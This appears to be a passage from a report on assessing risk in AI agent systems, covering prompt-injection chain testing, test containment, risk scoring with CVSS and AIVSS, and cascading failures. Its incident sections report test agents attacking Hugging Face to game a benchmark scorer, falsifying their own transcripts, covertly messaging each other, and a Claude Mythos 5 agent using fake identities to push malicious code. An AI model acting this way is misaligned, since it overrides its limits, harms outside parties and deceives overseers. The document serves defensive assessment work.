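The judge, GPT-4.1, scored 17 of the 22 scenarios. The researchers compared its scores with human labels on 99 final reports and found exact agreement in 76.8% of cases, or 98% if they also accepted differences of half a point. The judge scored higher than the human in 9.1% of cases and lower in 14.1%, so its errors partly cancelled out, and its mean of 0.27 was close to the human mean of 0.30. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing averages than for deciding whether a particular run succeeded. A person should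 check any run an assessor intends to report as a demonstrated chain. The comparison covered only final reports, so the judge's accuracy at the two earlier points is unknown.

Skipping retrieval also means the scores don't measure how often an agent would encounter hostile text. The researchers put the text directly into the search results, so the scores only measure what happens once the agent has read it. If an attack works in 20% of runs after the agent reads a hostile page, and the agent finds that page in one search in a hundred, the whole chain works in 0.2% of searches. If the attacker can email the page straight to the agent, the rate could be close to 20%. An assessor needs to estimate how likely the agent is to read the hostile text before using the scores to rank a chain by likelihood.

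For the most serious chains, it makes sense to follow the probe tests with a few tests that start where a real attacker would. These show whether the whole chain works, and if it doesn't, the earlier measurements can help explain why.

### Keeping a test from harming anyone else

If a test succeeds, the agent takes the harmful action. The support agent, for example, might email a customer's address to a stranger, so testers have to make sure neither the customer nor the stranger is real.

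*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) is a general overview of testing techniques published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It includes a template for rules of engagement, described there as the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a security test begins. The template is still a sensible starting point for written authorisation. But the guide was written long before language-model agents existed, and anyone who wants to cite it in a contract should first check whether NIST has revised or withdrawn it.

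Newer guidance covers agents specifically. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and two American security agencies, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) covers tests of agents' hacking abilities and of agents for cyber defence, especially where the agents have tools, credentials or network access. A company testing a support agent is not the main audience for either document, but many of the precautions would be the same:

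| Precaution | In a test of the support agent |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Run a separate copy of the agent on machines that the company will discard |
| Dummy accounts and data | Invent the customers, and use logins that work only in the test |
| Network limits | Allow connections only to listed addresses, and deliver all email to the testers |
| Written authorisation | Name the systems, dates, testers and permitted actions, and get consent from any vendor whose systems the test will touch |
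| Stop conditions | End the run if the agent tries to contact an unlisted address or use a real account |

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that, where possible, the test environment allow network traffic only to a strict list of addresses and route that traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise limiting communication between agents to the channels the test needs. Designers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes.

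Dummy accounts limit what a mistake can affect. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recommends disposable data and no production credentials for its most basic kind of isolated work. For attack testing, it recommends the strongest isolation, with automatic quarantine and all communication blocked by default. If such a test needs access to a production system, NVIDIA says the access should be narrower than an ordinary agent's. The article promotes NVIDIA's own isolation software, but the advice does not depend on it.

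Testers need a reliable way to stop a test when a stop condition is met. *Securing AI testing environments* advises rehearsing the emergency shutdown and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA add that testers should agree in advance on how to judge an incident's severity, and should check and strengthen the containment before restarting a test they had to stop.

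Testers should also tell the agent what is out of bounds. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend including any rules of engagement in the agent's instructions. These instructions cannot replace the other precautions. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards, and NVIDIA points out that prompts affect what an agent is likely to do but don't firmly limit what it can do.

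Containment makes tests less realistic, but often only slightly when testing an action chain. To find out whether the support agent would send a record to a stranger, the tester only needs to see the agent send the message, which can go to a fake mailbox. A simulated service works less well when the outcome depends on how the real one responds, as when the agent has to get past another company's checks.

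An agent can also go beyond the test without any hostile text prompting it. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. They treat actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so an agent does not cause a control incident merely by following the tester's planted text, but it does if it then acts against an outside company on its own initiative. Two tests in July 2026 show how this can happen.

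### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the first case, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

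On 8 July, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all got software packages from the same internal service. Some agents discovered through this service that others were running and found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI had unintentionally given most of these agents an impossible task.

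About 1,200 agents had joined this unsanctioned message board by 13 July, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on its servers and then moved further into its infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted information about how ExploitGym scored its tasks, so they could get credit for tasks they could not solve. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope.

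OpenAI's picture of the test left out the connection between agents created by the shared package service. A diagram showing thousands of separate agents would have been wrong if it omitted the one service they all used. Two agents sharing a memory store present the same problem. Assessors should look for shared components in the test environment as well as in the agent's normal setting. These would commonly include package stores, caches and logging systems.

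Many of the agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, because they believed the scorer would read it. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale. Testers who rely on transcripts to decide whether a chain occurred therefore need a second record that the agent cannot change. NVIDIA recommends keeping such a record for all high-risk work.

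OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A plan to stop the agents if they left the test environment would have made no difference without monitoring that could detect that they had left.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the internal model and withdrew researchers' access to it. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes using outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check the main findings and help identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent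 researchers.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, although OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. Their investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did. It cannot show whether OpenAI's planned fixes would prevent a repeat, because the fixes were outside the agreed scope and the investigators did not assess them.

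### The UK AI Security Institute and Claude Mythos 5

The second case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

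AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It also switched off the filters that normally block the models from helping with cyberattacks. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or acting against outsiders on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task.

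In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine runs (21% of its runs), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent. That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but notes that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

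Isolation partly worked, since no agent tried to break out of its test machine or attack AISI's own systems. But the agents could endanger people outside through a connection that AISI had opened on purpose. An assessor should therefore check separately whether a test environment protects the tester's own systems and whether it protects everyone else.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. AISI drew three lessons for evaluators. Internet access should need a specific justification each time, with finer controls on what agents can reach. Evaluators should monitor each test as it runs and be able to flag or block actions outside its scope. Designers should assume an agent may go beyond its task, limit the possible effects in advance, and check that the agent can solve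 the task by the intended route.

In both July cases, agents had been given tasks they could not, or apparently could not, complete as intended. This does not fully explain what happened at AISI, because agents also exceeded their scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. But checking that a task is solvable takes little effort and removes one reason for an agent to look for another way to complete it.

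AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had made the three changes and could resume most testing, although some security work remained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Anthropic's first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), had called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

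Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four cases because it did not include every test that had internet access. Testers should therefore try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before they start the agent, and keep a list of which tests had a connection.

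AISI's follow-up research in October examined whether the agent knew it was acting against real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

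These findings make it risky to rely on the agent's understanding of where a test ends. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. If the support agent emails an invented customer's address to a stranger during a contained test, the tester should record the chain as demonstrated, along with the agent's reasoning about the test. This applies even though an owner might argue that the agent suspected the customers were fake and would have behaved better with real ones.

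## Ranking chains by likelihood and impact

When an assessment finds more chains than the owner can fix at once, the usual approach is to rank them by risk. Ghosh and colleagues define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, given the context and the controls in place. Likelihood and severity are both hard to judge for a chain, because steps that look safe individually may cause harm together, and the likelihood of that harm depends on how the steps affect each other.

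### Scoring scenarios in CSA's addendum

CSA's addendum on agentic systems applies a risk matrix to a web application builder run by a vendor. The assessor starts with the workflow map, marks the sources of untrusted data, and writes a scenario for what could go wrong at each one. Web content is one such source. The assessor then scores each scenario for impact and likelihood and multiplies the two numbers:

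| Indirect injection from web content | Impact | Likelihood | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 4 | 3 | 12 | Medium-high |
| After controls | 4 | 2 | 8 | Medium |

The controls make the attack less likely to succeed, but a successful attack would do as much damage as before. To lower the impact, the owner would have to change what the agent can reach, for example by keeping production passwords out of the builder.

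These scores are illustrative judgements, not measurements, so small disagreements matter. If a second assessor had given the original scenario a likelihood of 2, it would have scored 8 before anyone added a control. The controls therefore lower the score by no more than a one-point disagreement about likelihood would. An owner can make the scores easier to check by recording the reason for each one, including any test results.

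Multiplying the scores can also put chains in a questionable order. A rare disaster (impact 5, likelihood 1) scores 5 and ranks below a minor nuisance (impact 2, likelihood 3), which scores 6. Keeping the two numbers in separate columns at least lets the owner see which chains could do serious damage.

The addendum's other two cases cover client onboarding and fraud detection. In systems like these, the likelihood and impact scores depend partly on who built the system. A bank that builds its own onboarding agent can inspect every step, test each link and remove a tool that makes a chain possible. A bank that gets the agent from a vendor must base its likelihood scores more on what the vendor discloses, and can reduce the impact mainly by limiting the data and accounts it provides.

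Autonomy also affects both the likelihood and impact scores. Suppose a fraud detection system only flags suspicious payments for an employee to review. A hostile message in a payment reference might produce a false alert, but the employee could dismiss it. If the system can freeze accounts by itself, the same message could lock a customer out of their money. If it can also choose its own steps, the likelihood of a lockout is harder to estimate.

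### What CVSS measures

Many security teams already rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an open standard that scores severity from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how hard a flaw is to exploit, including whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, what access they need first, and whether the attack requires a user to act. It also reflects the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data and systems remain correct) and availability. Scores of 9.0 or higher are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

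The current version, CVSS 4.0, scores damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems, which it calls subsequent systems. This is useful for agents because a hostile ticket might leave the support agent working normally but cause the refund agent to pay out money. OWASP advises assessors to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools, delegated tasks and messages to other agents. An assessor with a tool graph can find many of these systems on it.

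*The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026), which proposes its own scoring system for attacks on people, lists common criticisms of CVSS: its scores are coarse, do not adapt as threats change, do not reflect an organisation's circumstances, and fit AI systems poorly. The criticism about an organisation's circumstances applies mainly to the base score, since NIST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator* lets assessors refine the result with additional metrics.

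The poor fit with AI systems is harder to fix. CVSS scores a flaw, but an action chain may not contain one, as with the support agent's wrong disclosure. Ghosh and colleagues consider CVSS well suited to ordinary security vulnerabilities in an AI system but insufficient for judging harm to users. Their reason is that untrusted data passing through one tool can lead to harm elsewhere.

Assessors may also lack a published score to start from. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) deals with this by adapting the CVSS values of known software flaws that have similar entry points and preconditions. The researchers record their reasons for each choice, so a reviewer can disagree with one comparison without rejecting the whole analysis.

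### How AIVSS adds to CVSS

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to what the agent can do, because an agent can make an ordinary flaw much worse. In OWASP's example, a flaw that exposes a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Ken Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8* (2026).

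The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors. One of OWASP's worked examples is a cascading failure, in which an attacker sends a message through a customer-facing agent and causes errors in the agents behind it:

| Factor | What earns a full point | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, high-authority tools | 0.5 |
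| Language | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive its planning and tool calls | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its environment drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies widely, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action | 1 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles while running | 0.5 |
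| Multi-agent | Works in a complex group of agents | 1 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or generate and run code | 0.5 |

These add up to 8. The rest of the calculation uses two formulas:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × ThM

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount added to the CVSS score for the agent's capabilities. It is a portion of the difference between the CVSS score and 10, so the total cannot exceed 10. ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial controls, and 0.67 for strong ones.

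The example has a CVSS score of 7.1, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no effective controls:

AARS = (10 − 7.1) × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.2504

AIVSS = (7.1 + 2.2504) × 1 = 9.3504, which rounds to 9.4

The agents' capabilities therefore raise the flaw from high to critical.

AIVSS can also lead assessors to a different fix. In another example, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal over several conversations. The flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS, but the assistant's capabilities raise the AIVSS score to 7.1. OWASP concludes that restricting the assistant would help more than patching the flaw. For instance, removing its long-term memory would lower the factor sum from 6.5 to 5.5 and the AIVSS score to 6.3, which is medium.

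The formula is much less responsive when the CVSS score is already high. In one example, a flaw in an agent with access to code-generation tools scores 9.4 on CVSS and 9.9 on AIVSS. If the company required human approval for every action, the autonomy score would fall from 1 to 0, but the AIVSS score would still round to 9.9. To reflect the change, the assessor could also lower the CVSS score or count approval as a mitigation, but would have to avoid crediting the same control twice.

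### Where AIVSS makes ranking harder

OWASP scores an example for each of its ten core agentic risks, and the results leave little to separate them:

| Severity | Examples by CVSS score | Examples by AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a 9.4 should not automatically come before a 9.2. An owner with these ten risks would have seven tied for first place. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, and they all assume weak controls, so scores on a real list might be more spread out. But every example has a factor sum of at least 6.5. With that sum and OWASP's default settings, any flaw that scores 2 or more on CVSS is rated high or critical. OWASP is developing a decision-tree method that would turn severity bands into decisions about what to fix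 first.

The scores also depend on settings that have little evidence behind them. OWASP recommends a default threat multiplier of 0.97 because injection attacks need little technical work and attackers can use AI to turn a description into a working attack. A mapped chain that nobody has demonstrated might instead qualify as theoretical. In the cascading-failure example, changing the multiplier to 0.50 lowers the score from 9.4 (critical) to 8.3 (high). Neither multiplier is an estimate of how often attackers will try the chain or succeed.

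Strong controls lower the same example to 6.3. No flaw with strong controls can score above 6.7, however much damage it could do if the controls failed. OWASP says it set the 0.67 value by consensus and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their controls work. AIVSS applies the reduction to the whole score, so the score doesn't show how bad a successful attack would be, whereas CSA's matrix leaves impact at 4 after controls.

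Two assessors may also enter different values for the same chain. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* argues that CVSS scores already vary with the analyst. Lakera sells AI security products, but OWASP's example of a cascading failure shows how this could happen. The explanation describes the first agent as uncompromised because it only passes the message on, yet the CVSS entry gives that agent a high loss of availability, as if it had stopped working. A second assessor could reasonably enter no loss.

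### Multiplying the likelihood of each step

A simple way to estimate the likelihood of a chain in which every step must succeed is to multiply the chances of the steps. Suppose a hostile ticket has a 30% chance of making the support agent request an improper refund, and such a request has a 30% chance of getting past the refund agent. The estimate for the whole chain is then 9%.

That is correct only if the two outcomes are independent. If both agents use the same model, wording that fools the first may also fool the second. In the extreme case, the second agent fails whenever the first does, and the chain succeeds 30% of the time. The correct calculation uses the second agent's failure rate in cases where the first has already failed:

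P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)

If that second figure is 80%, the chain has a 24% chance of success, nearly three times the original estimate. A tester can measure the second figure by giving the refund agent the requests that the support agent produced after a successful attack, instead of testing each agent on unrelated attacks.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) studies a related case, in which one failure anywhere in a series of agents counts as a failure of the series. If each of d agents has the same chance V₁ of returning a wrong result under attack, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fails is:

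V_d = 1 − (1 − V₁)^d

With five agents that each fail 10% of the time, this gives about 41%. But the paper notes that models from the same family often share biases, which violates the formula's assumption that agents fail independently. If all five agents always failed on the same inputs, the true figure would be 10%. Shared weaknesses therefore make this formula too pessimistic, though they make the refund estimate too optimistic. The paper adds that later agents may partly correct earlier errors, which the formula also ignores.

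An assessor without test data can still account for some dependence between steps. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* scores attacks using a tree of steps and adjusts the difficulty of each step for the conditions an attacker has already established. If most of the alternative ways to reach a step are complex, the method treats the step as complex. This is more realistic than scoring each step alone, but taking the majority could hide an easy route. For example, if two of the three routes to the support agent's memory are difficult, the method could rate the memory as difficult to reach even though an attacker can easily reach it through a ticket.

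### Averages and rare successes

An attack with a low average score can still sometimes succeed completely, as happened in several tests of NVIDIA's research assistant. Suppose an attack on the refund agent succeeds in 2% of attempts. Its average score would be only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an attacker who can send 100 tickets, each with an independent 2% chance of success, has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Besides the average score, the owner needs to know how many attempts an attacker could make and how much one success would cost.

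Averaging different kinds of score can also lower the ranking of a serious flaw. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used an older version of AIVSS to assess a protocol that lets agents make payments. That version averaged the CVSS score and the agentic score, then applied the threat and mitigation factors. In one comparison, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 scored only 6.3, so accounting for the agent's capabilities made it look less severe. AIVSS version 0.8 can only add to the CVSS score before mitigation, so the same threat would score at least 8.9 without effective controls.

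OWASP now also warns assessors, "Do not average scores across findings." AIVSS scores put findings in order, but an increase from 5 to 6 does not represent the same increase in harm as one from 9 to 10. One critical chain and four low ones could average to a low score, even though the owner should fix the critical chain immediately.

### Severe chains with low-scoring steps

Scoring each step separately can miss a chain for the same reason that reviewing each component separately can. The support agent's three tool calls would all score low, so neither their average nor their highest score would reveal the possible leak. OWASP acknowledges the problem in its advice on reassessment, where it asks organisations to consider risks that arise from combinations of agents, tools and workflows and are not visible in any single part.

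*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* avoids this by assigning impact only to the attacker's final goal. In the support agent's chain, the assessor would give the damage from disclosing an address a single score and use the three steps only to judge how difficult the attack is. OWASP similarly scores a whole scenario in its cascading-failure example, although AIVSS has no rule for combining the scores of separate flaws.

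The same weakness affects software that scores actions while an agent runs. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that most safeguards in production evaluate each call separately. Its system also checks for seven known sequences, including data theft, credential theft and data destruction, and can raise an alarm before a sequence is complete. An unauthorised refund is not among the seven, so a company worried about payments would need to check that another part of the system covers them.

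Automated scores are also too error-prone to set the order of work on their own. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, using the older model GPT-4o. The paper's own method missed 3.93% of risky cases but wrongly flagged 36.68% of harmless ones. Sentinel missed 4.96% of risky cases but flagged 89.81% of harmless ones, and Progent missed 46.51% of risky cases.

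False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most actions are harmless. If 10 of 1,000 cases were risky and the error rates stayed the same, the paper's method would flag about 373 cases, of which fewer than 10 would be risky. The method could still reduce the number of cases an assessor has to examine, but the assessor would have to trace each flagged action to its possible consequences before deciding what to fix first.

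## Deciding how far to follow the effects

An agent's actions can have effects long after its last tool call, often in systems the assessor cannot see, so every assessment has to stop following them at some point. Published methods use or imply at least five stopping points, which can lead to different findings about the same agent.

### One email and what follows

AgentRaft's example of the transaction record, extended by a few steps, shows the differences. A user at a shop asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a customer's card payment. The agent sends the whole record, including the card number and security code. Suppose the record also has the wrong date, and the auditor uses an agent too:

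| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's agent reads the transaction record | The shop |
| 2 | The agent emails the whole record to the auditor | The shop |
| 3 | The auditor's agent reads the email and saves a copy | The auditor |
| 4 | It finds that the date does not match the bank statement and reports the payment as suspicious | The auditor |
| 5 | The card issuer blocks the customer's card | The card issuer |

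The shop agent's action chain has two tool calls, and everything from step 3 onwards is a downstream effect. Even without an attacker, the auditor receives card details they do not need, and a customer who did nothing wrong cannot use the card.

### Where each method stops

NVIDIA's approach is to check whether untrusted data can reach a sensitive tool, so the tracing can end at that tool. NVIDIA gives sending an email as an example of a sensitive action, so here the tracing can end at step 2. The shop can do this analysis from its own configuration. But if no outsider can alter the record, the assessor would find no untrusted data and report no problem, even though the card number leaks.

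NVIDIA advises analysing every potentially sensitive tool for the influence of untrusted data. Reading the record may itself use the employee's delegated authority, which would make the file reader the first sensitive tool. An assessor who stopped there would never examine the email.

AgentRaft stops following effects at the edge of the user's trust domain, which Lin and colleagues define as the user and the agent components that process data exclusively on the user's behalf. Anyone outside it who can see what the agent sends is a third party, such as an email recipient, the public or an external service that the user does not control. In the example, the domain ends between steps 2 and 3, so AgentRaft's formula for over-exposed data flags the card number and security code. A broad consent clause in a provider's terms of service does not excuse the disclosure, because it does not establish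 which disclosures this particular request justified.

When Lin and colleagues used this check on five existing agents, they found that 79.57% of the fields sent in the affected runs were neither intended by the user nor necessary for the task. But the method would not flag the wrong date, because the user asked the agent to send the date. It also leaves out transfers within the trust domain, so it would miss a copy of the card number in the agent's own memory.

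The word "exclusively" can make the domain's boundary hard to determine. A company that hosts the model and only processes prompts is probably inside the domain. If it also keeps prompts to improve its own products, it is arguably a third party, and the card number leaves the domain as soon as the record enters the prompt. Assessors who disagree about whether the company is a third party would stop following the effects at different steps.

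Taint tracing marks everything downstream of untrusted data, so it has no fixed end. In the example, its scope depends entirely on who can write to the record. If customers can fill in a payment reference, it marks the email. NVIDIA applies the rule to a single system, but the email carries the same text to the auditor, so by the same logic steps 3 to 5 are suspect too. If only trusted staff can edit the record, taint tracing marks nothing, even if the date is wrong.

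In practice, the shop cannot mark a run inside the auditor's software. The auditor's own assessor could start a new trace at step 3, because an email from the shop is outside data to the auditor. The two assessments might cover most of the chain, but only if someone combines them.

OWASP's work on cascading failures implies that an assessor should instead stop where something contains the fault. The assessor would follow the wrong date through the auditor's agent to the card issuer, unless a control, such as an employee who checks each report before it goes out, stopped it earlier. Of the five approaches, only this one leads directly to the blocked card, but it also requires the most knowledge of other people's systems.

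In the last stage of GovTech's framework, management accepts the remaining risk, and this can end an assessment at any step. The shop might restrict the file tool to dates and amounts, then accept the risk that a recipient will act on a wrong date. That decision covers only the risks somebody has identified. It also commits only the shop, although the customer is the one who loses the use of the card.

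| Stopping point | Last step examined | Does it catch the card details? | Does it catch the blocked card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive tool | 2 | Only if untrusted data could influence the email | No |
| Edge of the trust domain | 2, including what the auditor receives | Yes | No |
| Everything downstream of untrusted data | None if the record is trusted, otherwise up to 5 | Only if an outsider can write to the record | Only if an outsider can write to the record and the trace continues outside the shop |
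| Containment of the fault | Wherever a control stops the wrong date | Not by following the wrong date | Yes, if the assessor knows what the auditor's agent does |
| Accepted residual risk | Any | Only if someone listed it | Only if someone listed it |

### OWASP's cascading failures category

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts, lists cascading failures as its eighth entry, ASI08 (OWASP, 2025). *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, defines the category as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents and does more harm through their chained actions (Sotiropoulos, 2026). The slide with this definition is still labelled "Release Candidate", so the final list may word it differently.

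ASI08 covers how a fault spreads, whatever caused it. Snyk's training lesson on the category, *Cascading Failures*, explains that a problem confined to one compromised agent or input usually belongs under another entry, such as memory poisoning, a supply chain compromise or spoofed messages. It becomes a cascading failure when it spreads to other agents, sessions or domains and has effects beyond the original breach. One incident can therefore fall under two entries, one for its cause and one for its spread.

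Sotiropoulos's slides blur this boundary. They explain how cascades happen in almost the same words they use for memory poisoning, describing attackers who plant false content in an agent's context or memory. But their example may not involve an attacker. A detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack, either because it hallucinated or because someone injected a false alert. Other defence agents trust the alert and automatically shut down services and isolate parts of the network, causing an outage.

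SC Media's account of the list gives some observable symptoms, including rapid spread, feedback, and spread between tenants, meaning separate customers of a shared service. Snyk and PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* describe several ways a fault can travel:

| Route | How the fault spreads |
|---|---|
| From planner to executor | One agent makes a flawed plan and another carries it out without checking it |
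| Persistent memory | An agent saves a wrong conclusion and uses it in later plans |
| Automatic deployment | A coordinating agent sends a tainted release to every connected agent |
| Feedback loop | Agents rely on each other's outputs and reinforce the error |

A map can also miss routes that did not exist when the assessor drew it. Adversa AI, a security company, points out that agents can connect to new tools, data sources and agents while they run.

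### A cascade that looks like success

Snyk's main example, which is hypothetical, shows several of these routes at once. A company uses four agents to manage its cloud servers. The planning agent gets usage figures from an external interface, but a bug makes services that are 30% to 80% busy appear only 3% to 8% busy. The agent concludes that the company has far too many servers, saves that conclusion, and proposes reducing capacity.

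Nobody reads the proposal, because the company automatically approves changes that count as "low-risk efficiency optimization". The deployment agent removes capacity in several regions without rechecking the figures. The security agent finds no broken rule, so it approves the change too.

The monitoring agent then reports fewer alerts, busier servers and lower costs. Alerts have fallen because many requests never reach the overloaded services and health checks time out before raising an alarm. The planning agent records the change as a success and looks for more services to cut. Hours later, customers' applications start failing across several regions.

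Restoring the servers would not end the problem. The planning agent's memory would still list the cuts as successful, so it could propose them again in its next cycle. An assessor who follows a fault until something contains it therefore has to check the agents' memory as well as the systems they changed. Taint tracing might not help here, because the company would probably have treated the interface as a trusted source.

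The example is plausible, but there is less evidence for cascading failures than for some of the other risks on the OWASP list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, states that the ten risks are not theoretical. It names a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of them, but not for cascading failures. PointGuard AI's scenarios, which include financial trading and healthcare, don't name an incident either.

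### Limits on spread

Sotiropoulos recommends throttles, rate limits and separation between groups of agents. He also advises organisations to include cascades in their regular red teaming. PointGuard AI adds credentials that an agent receives only when it needs them for a task, and circuit breakers, which can automatically stop a planning agent's instructions from reaching the agent that carries them out.

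These controls suit some faults better than others. A rate limit could slow a defence system that was shutting off one server after another. It would not help the shop, because a single email is enough to expose the card number and get the card blocked.

Snyk advises halting when something is uncertain and never treating a conclusion as correct merely because another agent accepted it. In the cloud example, a separate checker could compare the planning agent's figure of 3% with recent traffic measurements. Snyk also recommends watching for missing signals, such as health checks that have stopped running, because fewer alerts may mean the alarms have failed.

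Snyk says approval rules should depend on how much a change could affect, not on its label. A capacity cut across several regions would then need a human reviewer even if an agent classed it as routine. Separating agents and limiting their privileges can keep a fault from spreading beyond the systems an agent is allowed to reach, though the fault can still spread among those systems. An assessor can justify stopping the trace of effects at such a limit only if someone has confirmed that the limit works.

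### One extension with nearly a million users

In 2025, an attacker used a hijacked pull request (a proposed code change) to put data-wiping instructions into Amazon's AI coding extension. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reports that the extension carried those instructions to nearly a million developers. That figure measures the compromised software's potential reach, not how many developers lost data.

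The spread happened through ordinary software distribution rather than through an agent's own action chain, in which the result of one tool call affects a later call. One altered release could reach many separate agents before any of them made a tool call. Each agent could then start a destructive chain on its own developer's computer, without any contact with the others.

Someone reading the log of one developer's agent would therefore learn almost nothing about the size of the incident. A company that used the extension could record Amazon as a party that could change its agent's instructions, and trace what those instructions might do on the company's own computers, but it would have little reason to map the extension's other users. Every user was downstream of Amazon, so the same assessment method could give the two companies very different scopes.

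The incident is also hard to classify. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list it under tool misuse, because the instructions used legitimate tools destructively. Someone focused on how the instructions reached users could call it a supply chain compromise, and its spread resembles PointGuard AI's automatic deployment route. An organisation that looked for similar cases only under ASI08 could miss it.

### Third parties and actions nobody can undo

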